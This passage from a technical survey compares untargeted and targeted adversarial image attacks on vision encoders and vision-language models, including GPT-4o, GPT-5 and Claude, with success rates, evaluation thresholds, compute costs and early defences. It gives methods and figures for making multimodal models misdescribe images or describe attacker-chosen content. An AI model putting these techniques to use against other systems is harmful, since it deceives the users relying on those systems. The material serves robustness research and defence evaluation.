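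Each new target still takes a lot of computation. Each round goes through 20 sources and four views of the target, so 300 rounds make 24,000 updates. An attack that fits each image separately needs about 300 updates per image, so the shared perturbation saves work only if the attacker uses the same target for more than about 80 images. After pre-training, AnyAttack needs one pass through its decoder for each new target.

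## What can be done with only the source image?

An attacker who has no label, caption or target image can still push a picture away from itself. The attack records the embedding of the source image, then looks for the perturbation that moves the embedding furthest from that point:

maximise d(E(x + δ), E(x)), with no pixel of δ larger than ε.

This attack is untargeted, and it needs only an encoder, which can be the victim's own or a surrogate.

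### Why the attack needs a random start

Projected gradient descent can't start from the source image itself. If d is the squared distance, its gradient is

∇d = 2Jᵀ(E(x + δ) − E(x)),

where the matrix J holds the effect of each pixel on each number in the embedding. At δ = 0 the two embeddings are identical, so the gradient is zero for any encoder. Cosine similarity has the same problem. If u is the perturbed embedding and v the clean one, the gradient of cos(u, v) with respect to u is

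(v/‖v‖ − cos(u, v) · u/‖u‖) / ‖u‖.

When u equals v, the cosine is 1 and the two terms cancel. The source image is the point of least distance, so the slope there is zero, as at the bottom of a valley.

Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the source image avoids the zero gradient at the start of the attack. Suppose an image has one pixel and its embedding is 3 + 2δ, where δ is the change to the pixel. The squared distance from the original embedding is 4δ², with a slope of 8δ, which is zero when δ = 0. At δ = 0.000001 the slope is only 0.000008, but projected gradient descent uses only its sign, so the first step is full size. The sign of the noise also determines whether the attack raises or lowers the embedding, since both directions increase the distance equally.

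Some losses avoid the problem. Zheng, Jiang and Deng (2024) compared attacks with and without captions in experiments on CLIP. Their image-only attack minimises the plain dot product E(x + δ) · E(x). Its gradient with respect to the perturbed embedding is E(x), which isn't zero. But if the encoder scales every embedding to length one, the dot product equals the cosine and has the same problem.

### Early attacks on internal features

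The first attacks of this kind changed the internal activations of image classifiers. *FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) reconstructed images from a classifier's features and found that label-guided attacks changed the predicted label but left much of the source image's content in the features.

Their attack sorts the activations at each position in each layer into those above and those below the average. It then weakens the strong ones and strengthens the weak ones, by maximising

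Σ (log ‖weak activations‖ − log ‖strong activations‖), summed over the layers.

They measured the damage by how the classes changed rank, where rank 1 is the classifier's answer. The table gives results for a ResNet-152 classifier, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and five attack steps.

| Attack | Label changed | Average old rank of the new label | Average new rank of the old label |
|---|---|---|---|
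| Cross-entropy, away from the predicted label | 99.5% | 21 | 247 |
| Margin loss, away from the predicted label | 99.6% | 5 | 22 |
| Towards the least likely class | 88.2% | 594 | 90 |
| Feature disruption | 97.7% | 413 | 380 |

Feature disruption changed slightly fewer labels than the two untargeted label-guided attacks, but it moved images to classes much less similar to the original class and removed more evidence of that class.

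The difference was larger on a captioning model whose image network had started as a public classifier. Ganeshan and colleagues attacked only the public version, at 8/255. Label-guided attacks reduced the captioning model's CIDEr score from 103.2 to between 47 and 49, while feature disruption reduced it to 4.9, close to the 2.8 scored on white-noise images.

*Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2019) instead reduced the standard deviation of the activations in one layer, like lowering the contrast of a photograph. Suppose three activations are 5, 1 and 0. Class A's score is the first activation, and class B's is the sum of the other two, so A leads by 4. Halving each activation's distance from the average of 2 gives 3.5, 1.5 and 1, and A's lead falls to 1. If all three activations became 2, B would lead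 by 2. This loss doesn't compare the image with its clean version, so the attack can start without noise.

The attack worked best on middle layers, because in early layers the perturbation budget limits how far the spread can fall, and in late layers there is little spread left to remove. The attack used ordinary classifiers as surrogates, but it also affected models that locate objects or label every pixel. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, detection scores were 52% lower than under the best competing attack, and pixel-labelling scores were 31% lower.

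Naseer and colleagues returned to the simpler approach of maximising the distance between clean and perturbed features. Their self-supervised attack transforms the image at the first step to create the initial difference that the gradient needs. They found that distorting the features more improved transfer, even though the attack used no information about class boundaries. Also in 2020, Qizhang Li, Yiwen Guo and Hao Chen considered an attacker who has no suitable public model and trains a surrogate on a few dozen images. Attackers rarely need to do this now, because they can download CLIP encoders trained on hundreds of millions of images.

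### Attacking the patches

Researchers now mostly attack the encoders of vision-language models instead of classifiers. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang et al., 2025) minimises the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed vectors of the image's patches. A CLIP encoder also outputs one vector for the whole image, but models such as LLaVA pass only the patch vectors to the language model, so an attack on the whole-image vector affects the patch vectors only indirectly.

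On LLaVA-1.5 7B, a perturbation of 2/255 that attacked the whole-image vector reduced the captioning score from 115.5 to 43.6. Attacking the patches reduced it to 10.8, and attacking both reduced it to 22.0. The choice of distance mattered about as much. With Euclidean distance, attacking the patches reduced the score only to 46.9. Mei and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distance concentrates the change in a few dimensions, which the language model may hardly use.

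They also prove that if the link to the language model is linear and maps no direction to zero, a change in the patches must change what the language model receives, though not necessarily its answer. At 4/255, the attack lowered captioning scores on MS-COCO by an average of 94.5% across three models, but accuracy on VQAv2, a question-answering dataset, by only 45.2%. When answering questions, the models paid more attention to the words of the question and less to the image.

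The same perturbed image works for every task, so the attacker doesn't have to repeat the computation for each question. Mei and colleagues estimate that attacking all the MS-COCO images took 5.3 hours, compared with 41.9 hours for a white-box attack through the whole model. However, their attack used 50 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255, while the white-box attack's limit was 4/255. When both limits were 4/255, their attack took 8.5 hours, about a fifth of the white-box time, and reduced the captioning score to 7.1, while the white-box attack reduced it to 3.1.

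A perturbation computed on ordinary CLIP transferred less well to models with other encoders. At 16/255, it reduced MiniGPT-4's captioning score from 96.7 to 55.2. A perturbation computed on a CLIP encoder trained to resist embedding attacks reduced the score to 8.9. Mei and colleagues argue that attacking a resistant encoder requires larger changes to the image's meaning, which other encoders also detect.

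### The same encoder with and without a target

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, ran untargeted and targeted attacks on the encoders of four open vision-language models. The untargeted attack maximises the mean squared distance from the source embedding, and the targeted one minimises the distance to a target image's embedding. Only the untargeted attack needs noise at the start, and it uses a standard deviation of one millionth of the brightness range.

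The tests used 1,000 ImageNet images, each paired with a random target image, and ran for 50 steps. A small language model judged whether the victim's description differed from the original one or matched the target. The table gives success rates at budgets of 0.05 and 0.20 of the brightness range, or about 13/255 and 51/255.

| Victim | Untargeted, 0.05 / 0.20 | Targeted, 0.05 / 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
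| Granite-Vision-3.2 2B | 99.8 / 99.8% | 41.2 / 45.9% |
| FastVLM 7B | 99.8 / 99.4% | 26.4 / 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 93.7 / 97.5% | 9.2 / 25.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0 / 97.1% | 2.0 / 1.6% |

The untargeted attack was already close to its maximum effect at the smallest budget. The largest budget can change a pixel by 51 brightness levels, which is not a faint change. Zini and colleagues don't compare their results with random noise of the same size.

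The targeted rates are low partly because the attack was simple. MPCAttack had no access to the models it attacked, but it reached 32.5% on a larger Qwen2.5-VL model at a budget of 16/255, though with a different judge. So we can't conclude from Phi-3.5's 2% rate that it would resist a better targeted attack.

Computing gradients through the encoder alone also saved memory and time. The four encoders contain between 1.6% and 18% of their models' parameters. Memory use fell from 44–47% of an 80-gigabyte graphics card to 13–16%. An attack on Qwen2.5-VL took about 100 seconds through the encoder, while one through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without succeeding.

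### What a caption adds

An embedding can change a lot without changing the model's answer. Suppose one number in an embedding separates dogs from other animals and another records the lighting. An attack guided by the image alone weights changes to the two numbers equally. With a caption such as "a dog on a beach", the attack can favor the first number, because changing it moves the image away from the caption.

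Co-Attack (2022) was an early method that used both images and captions. It changes a word in the caption as well as the pixels, and chooses the two changes so that they reinforce each other. In Zheng and colleagues' Flickr30k test, CLIP's accuracy was 25.6% under the image-only attack, 17.2% under separate attacks on image and text, and 7.3% under Co-Attack. Some of the gain over the image-only attack comes from altering the text, which an attacker can't always do.

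Zheng and colleagues' own method, which reduced CLIP's accuracy to zero in that test, can leave the text unchanged and use the captions only to guide the perturbation. On ALBEF, a model that also combines image and text features in a third network, the attack reduced accuracy from 95.9% to 47.4% with the image alone and to 0.7% with captions. A single caption-guided step reduced it to 38.0%, lower than the full image-only attack did.

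Captions helped much less when the attack had to transfer to other models. Set-level guidance, introduced in 2023, uses several captions and several resized copies of each image. Zheng and colleagues compared it with Co-Attack and with a version of their own method that also changes one word of each caption. They computed all the attacks on ALBEF. The table shows the percentage by which each attack reduced the share of images for which each model ranked a correct caption first.

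| Method | ALBEF (white-box) | TCL | CLIP, vision transformer | CLIP, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate image and text attacks | 65.7% | 17.6% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
| Co-Attack | 77.2% | 15.2% | 23.6% | 25.1% |
| Set-level guidance | 97.4% | 45.8% | 33.6% | 36.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, with resized copies | 99.1% | 46.9% | 36.1% | 39.0% |
| The same with gradient averaging | 97.6% | 52.3% | 36.9% | 39.7% |

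On ALBEF, Co-Attack did better than separate attacks, but it did worse on every other model. The later methods transferred well to TCL, which has the same design as ALBEF, but on the CLIP models they gained only a few percentage points over separate attacks. All the methods in the table change both image and text, so the results don't isolate how much captions help an image perturbation transfer.

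### One perturbation for many images

The data-free method of 2018 computes an untargeted universal perturbation for classifiers, a single δ that works on many images. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, compute universal perturbations on CLIP encoders and offer both goals:

- Untargeted: minimise the average of cos(E(x + δ), E(x)) over many images.
- Targeted: maximise the average of cos(E(x + δ), G(c)) over many images, where c is the text the attacker chooses.

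The untargeted version uses only unlabelled images.

X-Transfer draws on up to 64 surrogate encoders but uses only a few at each step. It scores encoder i by Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ), where Rᵢ is a running average of its loss, nᵢ is how often the attack has used it, and n is the total number of uses. A high loss means the perturbation has not yet fooled that encoder. The second term favours rarely used encoders. After 100 total uses, it is 1.5 for an encoder used four times and 0.6 for one used 25 times. The attack picks the encoders with the highest scores, averages their losses and takes one step.

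Huang and colleagues tested the perturbations on nine other CLIP encoders and eight image collections, at 12/255. They measured success as the percentage fall in classification accuracy. The data-free method averaged 40.7%, and the best earlier method designed for CLIP averaged 51.6%. X-Transfer's objective averaged 48.4% with one surrogate, 69.2% with a pool of 16 and 75.6% with a pool of 64.

Most of this gain came from having more encoders, since picking them at random from the pool of 16 still gave 66.9%. The scoring rule added only 2.3 points. Using a few encoders at a time mainly reduces computing time. With one encoder per step, computing the perturbation took 0.3 days on one graphics processor, compared with 8 days when all 16 were used in every step, and the results were about as good.

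The perturbations also worked on vision-language models. The table shows the percentage drop in MS-COCO captioning scores with the pool of 64. The targeted figures are averages over ten target texts.

| Victim | Untargeted perturbation | Targeted perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo 3B | 53.3% | 70.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 29.6% | 45.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 28.6% | 40.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 64.1% | 52.2% |

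On three of the four models, pulling images towards a text did more damage than pushing them away from the originals, even though this test counted any loss of caption quality. Kurakin and colleagues had found something similar on classifiers with their least-likely-class attack. A distant target gives the search a consistent direction, which the source image alone doesn't provide.

The targeted perturbations often conveyed the main object in the target text but not the exact text. When the target was "A great white shark flying over a bridge", LLaVA described a shark flying over a city. When the target was a threat to destroy someone's belongings, it described a cityscape with luggage and bags.

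Newer attacks that fit the noise to each image mostly outperform X-Transfer. Li and colleagues, who introduced MPCAttack, tested untargeted attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0. The average success rate was 49.0% for X-Transfer, 78.7% for M-Attack and 90.6% for MPCAttack. On Claude 3.5, X-Transfer did slightly better than M-Attack (55.7% against 53.2%), although it used one fixed pattern for every image.

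### Why the source can't specify an answer

The objective measures how far an embedding has moved, but not in which direction. If one perturbation turns the embedding by 60 degrees towards pictures of trucks and another turns it by 60 degrees towards pictures of cats, both perturbed embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the source, so the objective scores them equally.

The outcome of an untargeted attack isn't necessarily random. Huang and colleagues applied an untargeted universal perturbation to several image collections and recorded how a CLIP encoder classified the results. It classified 99.2% of CIFAR-100 images as "ray" and 76.0% of traffic signs as an ice warning. The most common label was "cheese factory" for a collection of scenes, at 30.7%, and "jay" for ImageNet, at 18.0%. The attack's objective didn't include any of these labels. To people, the perturbations looked like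 buildings.

Captions make the result more predictable but still don't let the attacker choose it. When Zheng and colleagues pushed CIFAR-10 images away from their true class, CLIP usually gave the class it had previously ranked second. An attacker who wanted a different answer could try many random starts and keep any that produced it. But choosing among the results would require a target, and with open-ended descriptions there might be no suitable result.

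## How do success and cost compare once measured the same way?

Untargeted attacks on vision-language models usually have higher success rates than targeted ones, but the two rates often come from different papers, which use different images and different rules for counting a success. Li and colleagues, who introduced MPCAttack in March 2026, tested both kinds of attack on the same victim models, which allows a more direct comparison.

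### Two tests for one answer

As in the tests of target images described earlier, a language model acts as the judge and rates the similarity of two descriptions from 0 to 1. To test both goals, the victim describes the source image as well as the target and perturbed images, each in one sentence of at most 20 words. If D(x) is the victim's description of image x and S is the judge's rating, the usual tests are:

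- Targeted success: S(D(x′), D(xₜ)) is at least 0.5.
- Untargeted success: S(D(x′), D(x)) is below 0.5.

Suppose the source image shows a dog on a beach, the target image shows a red bus, and the victim describes the perturbed image as "a blurry pattern of coloured stripes". The judge might rate this answer 0.1 against both descriptions, in which case the attack passes the untargeted test and fails the targeted one. An answer that mentions both the dog and the bus could fail the untargeted test and pass the targeted one, because the judge is instructed to give a high rating when one description only adds information to the other.

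Raising the threshold makes targeted success harder and untargeted success easier. A judge that gives higher ratings has the opposite effect, raising the targeted success rate and lowering the untargeted one.

Li and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful only if it scores above 0.5, while Jia and colleagues also count a score of exactly 0.5. The judge's instructions list 0.5 both as the top of the range for "related but not highly similar" and as the bottom of the range for "same subject". The choice of threshold could noticeably change the measured success rate if the judge tends to give round numbers.

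### MPCAttack on both tests

The table gives MPCAttack's success rates on four commercial models, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 300 steps.

| Victim | ImageNet, targeted | ImageNet, untargeted | Flickr30K, targeted | Flickr30K, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 98.7% | 23.2% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 99.2% | 24.8% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78.9% | 97.6% | 12.9% | 38.0% |
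| Claude 3.5 | 8.2% | 66.7% | 15.5% | 65.2% |
| Average | 63.4% | 90.6% | 19.1% | 54.9% |

Subtracting the targeted rate from the untargeted rate gives the minimum share of images whose description matched neither the source nor the target. On ImageNet, this minimum was 11% for GPT-5 and 58% for Claude 3.5. Claude 3.5 was therefore much harder to steer than to disrupt, whereas GPT-5 usually described the target once the attack had any effect.

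Both rates almost certainly come from the same perturbed images, so the 90.6% is the untargeted score of an attack that also had a target. The supplement doesn't state this outright, but its algorithm produces one image for each pair of source and target, with a loss that pulls the image towards the target and pushes it away from the source. The evaluation compares the victim's answer with both the source and target descriptions.

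Li and colleagues varied a constant that sets how strongly an attack is pulled towards its target. Lowering it from 2 to 0.5 raised average untargeted success on four open models only slightly, from 92.4% to 94.4%, but cut targeted success from 65.6% to 25.8%.

The Flickr30K results are lower partly because the references are different. Li and colleagues compared the victim's answers with human captions of the source and target photographs instead of with the victim's own descriptions of them. Each photograph has five captions that emphasise different things, and they suggest that a model's description may not cover them all. A victim could describe the target correctly and still score below 0.5 against a person's caption of it. The photographs may also lower the results, because many of them show people, and an answer that describes the target could still resemble a caption of the source.

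Li and colleagues ran another test with yes/no questions from MME, a benchmark for vision-language models. They measured untargeted success with questions about the source image and targeted success with questions about the target image. MPCAttack averaged 48.9% untargeted and 36.4% targeted on the four commercial models, but on GPT-4o the targeted rate was higher, at 63.4% against 48.9% untargeted. The two rates come from different questions, so an attack can count as a targeted success without counting as an untargeted one. A model can also answer a yes/no question correctly or incorrectly by chance.

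### How much untargeted success comes from noise?

An attack can have a high untargeted success rate even when it almost never produces its target. In Li and colleagues' ImageNet test, Chain of Attack had a targeted rate of 0.1% or 0.2% on each commercial model. Its untargeted rate was 7.4% on GPT-4o, 5.1% on GPT-5 and 5.5% on Gemini 2.0, but 36.1% on Claude 3.5.

The perturbation may have disturbed Claude 3.5 more than the other models, but Claude may also describe the same picture differently each time. For example, it could describe a clean photograph as "a golden retriever" once and "waves on a sunny beach" the next time. Both descriptions could be true, but a judge might rate their similarity at 0.3, which would count as an untargeted success even though there was no attack.

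A clean-image control would help settle this. The victim model would describe each unaltered source image twice, and the tester would count how often the two descriptions scored below 0.5. Li and colleagues report no such control. Xie and colleagues, who introduced Chain of Attack, include clean images in their GPT-4o results but give only a similarity score for them and leave the success rates blank.

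Without a control, Chain of Attack's untargeted rate can serve as a rough upper limit on the noise, assuming that its perturbation doesn't make descriptions more consistent. If 36.1% of clean images would fail the test on Claude 3.5, then MPCAttack's 66.7% means that it changed about 48% of the descriptions that would otherwise have passed:

(66.7 − 36.1) / (100 − 36.1) = 0.48.

The same correction barely changes GPT-5's 99.2%, so the noise could account for much of the untargeted rate on Claude 3.5 but very little of the rate on GPT-5.

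The untargeted test is even worse at distinguishing attacks with human captions. On Flickr30K, Chain of Attack and M-Attack had nearly the same untargeted rates on Claude 3.5, 51.4% and 51.6%, but M-Attack's targeted rate was 8.9%, more than five times Chain of Attack's 1.6%.

Targeted attacks have a much lower baseline success rate, because an answer rarely matches a randomly chosen target by accident. Chain of Attack reports a targeted rate of 11.4% on GPT-4o, which is higher only because it includes half points. The implied share of full successes is 0.3%.

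*VisInject* also measured separately how often attacks changed an answer and how often they produced the attacker's target phrase. It used 6,615 pairs of answers from four open models, with each pair answering the same question about a clean image and its perturbed version. A program that compares wording detected a change in 66.4% of pairs, while a language model rated the change as substantial or complete in 46.6%. Only 50 answers (0.76%) contained a fragment related to the target phrase, and two contained the phrase itself or something very close to it.

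The wording measure counts harmless paraphrases as changes. BLIP-2 gave the same answer in all of its 2,205 pairs, while the other models' answers changed in at least 99% of theirs. The attack in *VisInject* targeted an exact phrase using a generator designed for target images, so the 0.76% rate is not typical of image-guided attacks.

### Raising the threshold

In May 2026, Wang, Ma and colleagues introduced PRAF-Attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. They tested eight targeted attacks at five thresholds, using 1,000 image pairs and twelve victim models.

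PRAF-Attack builds on M-Attack's use of random crops and several surrogate models, with three changes. It starts with the target image reduced to 56 by 56 pixels, then uses versions at 112 and 224 pixels. At each stage, it selects intermediate layers in the surrogates by comparing the gradient that would bring a layer's patch features closer to the target with the gradient that would bring the final embedding closer. It favours layers where the two gradients point in similar directions. Within those layers, it matches only the 60% of patches that already most resemble the target.

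In a test on 100 image pairs and five models, the complete attack had an average success rate of 81.4%. Removing the selection of intermediate layers lowered it the most, to 62.8%. Removing the patch selection lowered it to 76.2%, and removing the gradual increase in resolution, to 77.6%.

The next table shows how the threshold affects targeted success, averaged over six commercial models.

| Attack | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
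|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 43.4% | 26.1% | 19.9% | 10.1% | 2.0% |
| FOA-Attack | 47.9% | 29.8% | 22.9% | 11.9% | 2.7% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 60.4% | 42.2% | 33.1% | 19.3% | 4.6% |
| MPCAttack | 66.9% | 47.1% | 37.6% | 20.8% | 5.2% |
| PRAF-Attack | 75.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% | 30.5% | 9.6% |

PRAF-Attack's average success rate falls from 75.1% at the usual threshold of 0.5 to 30.5% at 0.8, so more than half of its successes at 0.5 come from descriptions that match the target only moderately well. On GPT-5.4, its success rate falls from 60.8% at 0.5 to 17.7% at 0.8 and 3.0% at 0.9.

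A success rate at the 0.9 threshold is hard to interpret without knowing the highest rate possible. Even if the victim model described the clean target image twice, the two descriptions might not always score 0.9. PRAF-Attack succeeded almost equally often on LLaVA-1.6 13B and InternVL3.5 14B at 0.5 (88.6% and 89.5%), but much more often on LLaVA at 0.9 (39.5% against 16.7%). This may be because LLaVA describes similar pictures in more uniform terms.

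PRAF-Attack remained first on every model at every threshold, but the order below it sometimes changed with the threshold. MPCAttack beat M-Attack-v2 on all six commercial models at 0.5. At 0.8, M-Attack-v2 was ahead by 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points on GPT-4o and two Claude models, and at 0.9 MPCAttack was slightly ahead again. Differences this small could come from the choice of image pairs.

The size of an attack's lead also depends on the threshold. PRAF-Attack succeeded 1.1 times as often as MPCAttack at a threshold of 0.5 and 1.8 times as often at 0.9, but the gap in percentage points shrank from 8.2 to 4.4.

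*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes the order of methods as consistent at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. This is broadly true, but at 0.3 its new attack scored slightly lower than M-Attack-v2 on one of three reasoning models (79.7% against 80.5%), though its average similarity on that model was higher (0.456 against 0.426).

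Such reversals follow from how the success rate works. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which varies the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 on 19 models, defines the rate at threshold τ as

ASR(τ) = (100/N) · (number of images with sᵢ > τ),

where sᵢ is the similarity score for image i and N is the number of images. Suppose one attack scores 0.6 on each of three images, while another scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. At a threshold of 0.5, the first succeeds on 100% and the second on 67%. At 0.8, the first succeeds on none and the second still on 67%.

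Average similarity doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the success rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, because an image with a score of 0.6 counts as a success for 60% of those thresholds. However, an average of 0.5 could mean that every answer partly matched the target, or that half matched it perfectly and the rest not at all. The average and the success rate are therefore more informative together.

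### Changing the judge or the surrogates

A different judge can change the success rate as much as a better attack does. Shahgir and colleagues had two language models, GPT-6.1 Terra and Qwen3.8-27B, score the same 36,000 pairs of captions. Their scores were highly correlated (0.94), but GPT-6.1 Terra's were 0.116 higher on average. PRAF-Attack with five surrogates had an average success rate on six open models of 72.6% with Qwen as the judge and 82.4% with GPT-6.1 Terra.

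*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that success rates differed between judges, in this case Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On one victim model, M-Attack's success rate was 18.8% with Claude and 25.2% with Gemini. The paper's own attack ranked first on all five victim models with both judges, but on one model the order of M-Attack and FOA-Attack depended on the judge.

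*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) compared its judge with human evaluators, using a threshold of 0.3 for the judge. Human evaluation gave success rates of 92%, 79% and 62% on three victim models, and the judge's rates were close to these for several wordings of the description request. This supports using a judge, but not necessarily with a threshold of 0.5, which would give lower rates. The paper also reports a 95% confidence interval of 90.2% to 98.4% for M-Attack's 96% success rate, which corresponds to a test with 100 images. At a success rate of 60%, the 95% interval extends about ten percentage points either way with 100 images and three with 1,000.

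Some of the difference between attacks comes from their surrogate models. M-Attack normally uses three CLIP encoders, while MPCAttack and PRAF-Attack use five encoders with more varied training. When Wang and colleagues ran the older attacks with the same five encoders, the differences on six open models shrank.

| Attack | Usual surrogates | Same five surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 56.3% | 68.1% |
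| FOA-Attack | 60.4% | 72.5% |
| M-Attack-v2 | 74.4% | 78.7% |
| MPCAttack | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| PRAF-Attack | 87.7% | 87.7% |

MPCAttack's lead over M-Attack-v2 fell from 5.5 percentage points to 1.2. PRAF-Attack kept a lead of nearly eight points over MPCAttack, so its advantage can't come from its surrogates.

Results from different papers may not be comparable even when the surrogates, budget and number of steps match. MPCAttack's targeted success on Qwen2.5-VL 7B was 32.5% in Li and colleagues' test, 76.5% in Wang and colleagues' and 69.7% in Jia and colleagues'. These differences must have another cause, perhaps the image pairs, the judge or the way each group prepared images for the victim. Comparisons within one paper are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

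### What each kind of guidance costs

An attack may require data collection, training, computation for each image or queries to the victim model. The table gives typical examples from the attacks described so far.

| Guidance and method | Data to collect | Work per image | Training beforehand | Queries to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source image alone | none | about 50 steps through one encoder | none | none |
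| Source images, one universal perturbation | unlabelled images | adding the finished noise | 0.3 days on one graphics processor with a pool of 16 encoders | none |
| Target text, AttackVLM | one sentence | 100 steps through one encoder | none | none, or about 800 for the refinement |
| Target image, optimised separately | one picture | 300 steps through three to five encoders | none | none |
| Target image, trained generator | one picture, plus training images | one or a few passes through the generator | hundreds of thousands of steps | none |
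| Class label, using only the victim's labels | a starting picture of the target class if the attack is targeted | little computation | none | thousands |

Computation is the main resource that a separately optimised attack uses. Shahgir and colleagues estimate that one forward pass through three small encoders takes 0.09 trillion operations, and that the backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about the same number. Three hundred steps therefore take about 54 trillion operations, close to the 57 trillion they give for PRAF-Attack.

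PRAF-Attack takes 893 trillion operations with five surrogate encoders, nearly 16 times as many as with three. The increase is this large because the set of five includes a much bigger CLIP encoder. Average success on the six open models rose from 61.6% with three encoders to 72.6% with five. Running the three-encoder version for 600 steps instead of 300 raised success to 66.8% and only doubled the number of operations.

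More computation doesn't guarantee more success. With the same three surrogates, PRAF-Attack succeeded on 61.6% of images and M-Attack-v2 on 50.5%, though PRAF-Attack used about one twenty-fourth of the computation. M-Attack-v2 took 1,366 trillion operations per image because it uses many crops and several targets at each step.

Measured in seconds, the differences look smaller. Wang and colleagues report the following average times per image on A100 graphics cards:

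- Chain of Attack: 68 seconds
- MPCAttack: 85 seconds
- M-Attack: 105 seconds
- PRAF-Attack: 109 seconds
- M-Attack-v2: 140 seconds
- FOA-Attack: 245 seconds

M-Attack-v2 took only 1.3 times as long as PRAF-Attack in this test. Each attack used its usual surrogates, and running time also depends on how well the software uses the hardware. FOA-Attack is slow mainly because it uses optimal transport, which PRAF-Attack avoids by selecting patches directly.

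### When does a generator pay for itself?

SPARK, Shahgir and colleagues' generator, needs only 0.37 trillion operations for an image with four passes, but training it took 13.1 million trillion. The break-even point is the number of images at which the savings cover the training:

N = training cost / (cost of the optimised attack − cost of using the generator).

Compared with 300 steps of PRAF-Attack on three encoders, this gives 13,100,000 / (57.0 − 0.37), or about 231,000 images. Compared with the five-encoder version, it gives 13,100,000 / (893.3 − 0.37), or about 14,700 images. At Wang and colleagues' speed of 109 seconds per image, that version would take about 19 days to attack 14,700 images on one card.

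This calculation assumes a single successful training run. It leaves out the work of collecting the 50,400 training pairs and developing the generator. It also treats the two attacks as equally effective, although SPARK succeeded on 53.4% of images and the five-encoder attack on 72.6%.

Dividing each attack's operations per image by its success rate accounts for the difference in success rates. The optimised attack needs 893.3 / 0.726, or about 1,230 trillion operations per success, and the generator needs 0.37 / 0.534, or about 0.7 trillion. The generator's total compute then falls below the optimised attack's after about 10,700 successes, which would take the generator about 20,000 attempts. This comparison applies only if the attacker can replace failed images with others. Someone who needs one particular image to work may prefer the optimised attack because it succeeds more often.

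Using SPARK's noise as a starting point reduces the savings in computation but keeps the higher success rate. With five encoders, 100 steps from SPARK's noise worked about as well as 300 steps from random noise. The computation saved then makes up for the training after about 22,000 images.

These break-even points don't apply to anyone who downloads SPARK's published weights, which save computation from the first image.

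A generator may need to be retrained when the perturbation budget changes, whereas an optimised attack needs only a new limit on the perturbation. When Shahgir and colleagues took noise from a generator trained for a budget of 16/255 and shrank it to fit 8/255, the attack succeeded on at most 5.3% of images. A generator trained for 8/255 succeeded on 22.1%, about the same as PRAF-Attack's 22.5%.

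## Do defences work equally well against both?

The most common defence is adversarial training. At each training step, an attack perturbs the images, and the model learns to give them their correct labels anyway. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [max over δ of L(x + δ, y)], with no pixel of δ larger than ε,

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The inner problem is the ordinary untargeted attack, and the outer one adjusts the model to the worst images that the attack finds.

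Adversarial training usually uses untargeted examples because they cover every target. If no perturbation within the budget can change a photograph's label, none can change it to "cup". The reverse doesn't hold, since an attack that can't change the label to "cup" might still change it to "bowl". One-step attacks are an exception because of label leaking, in which the model learns to infer the true label from a perturbation that was computed using it.

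In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) used only targeted adversarial examples in their ImageNet training and reported results only for targeted attacks. Their method penalised differences between a model's raw scores for the clean and perturbed versions of an image. They reported that the classifier correctly labelled 27.9% of images under a targeted attack at 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

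A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the published model with up to 1,000 steps in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Under a targeted attack, the model gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images and the correct class for 0.6%. Under an untargeted attack, its accuracy was 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues replied that their figures came from other, unreleased models.

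Kannan and colleagues followed earlier advice that targeted results are more meaningful on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues argue that this advice applies to attacks but not to defences. A targeted attack must produce a chosen class rather than any error, which makes it harder to carry out and easier to defend against. Targeted results are therefore stronger evidence for an attack than untargeted results, but weaker evidence for a defence.

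Robust classifiers also tend to be less accurate on ordinary images. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) compared 83 defended classifiers with 80 undefended ones. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the defended classifiers averaged 87.7% accuracy and the undefended ones 94.0%. On ImageNet, the figures were 71.7% and 75.8%. The two groups contain different architectures and several kinds of defence, so these gaps are only a rough guide to how much adversarial training reduces accuracy.

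### TeCoA and FARE

Many defences for vision-language models retrain only the image encoder. The defender then needs a reference for how the encoder should represent a perturbed image, and can use a text or the source image, just as an attacker can.

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, used texts. Their method, TeCoA, turns each class name into a sentence cₖ, such as "A photo of a dog", and trains CLIP's image encoder E to

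minimise the average of max over δ of −log[exp(cos(E(x + δ), G(c_y))) / Σₖ exp(cos(E(x + δ), G(cₖ)))],

where c_y is the sentence for the true class. This is adversarial training for a classifier built from sentences.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced FARE, which uses neither labels nor texts:

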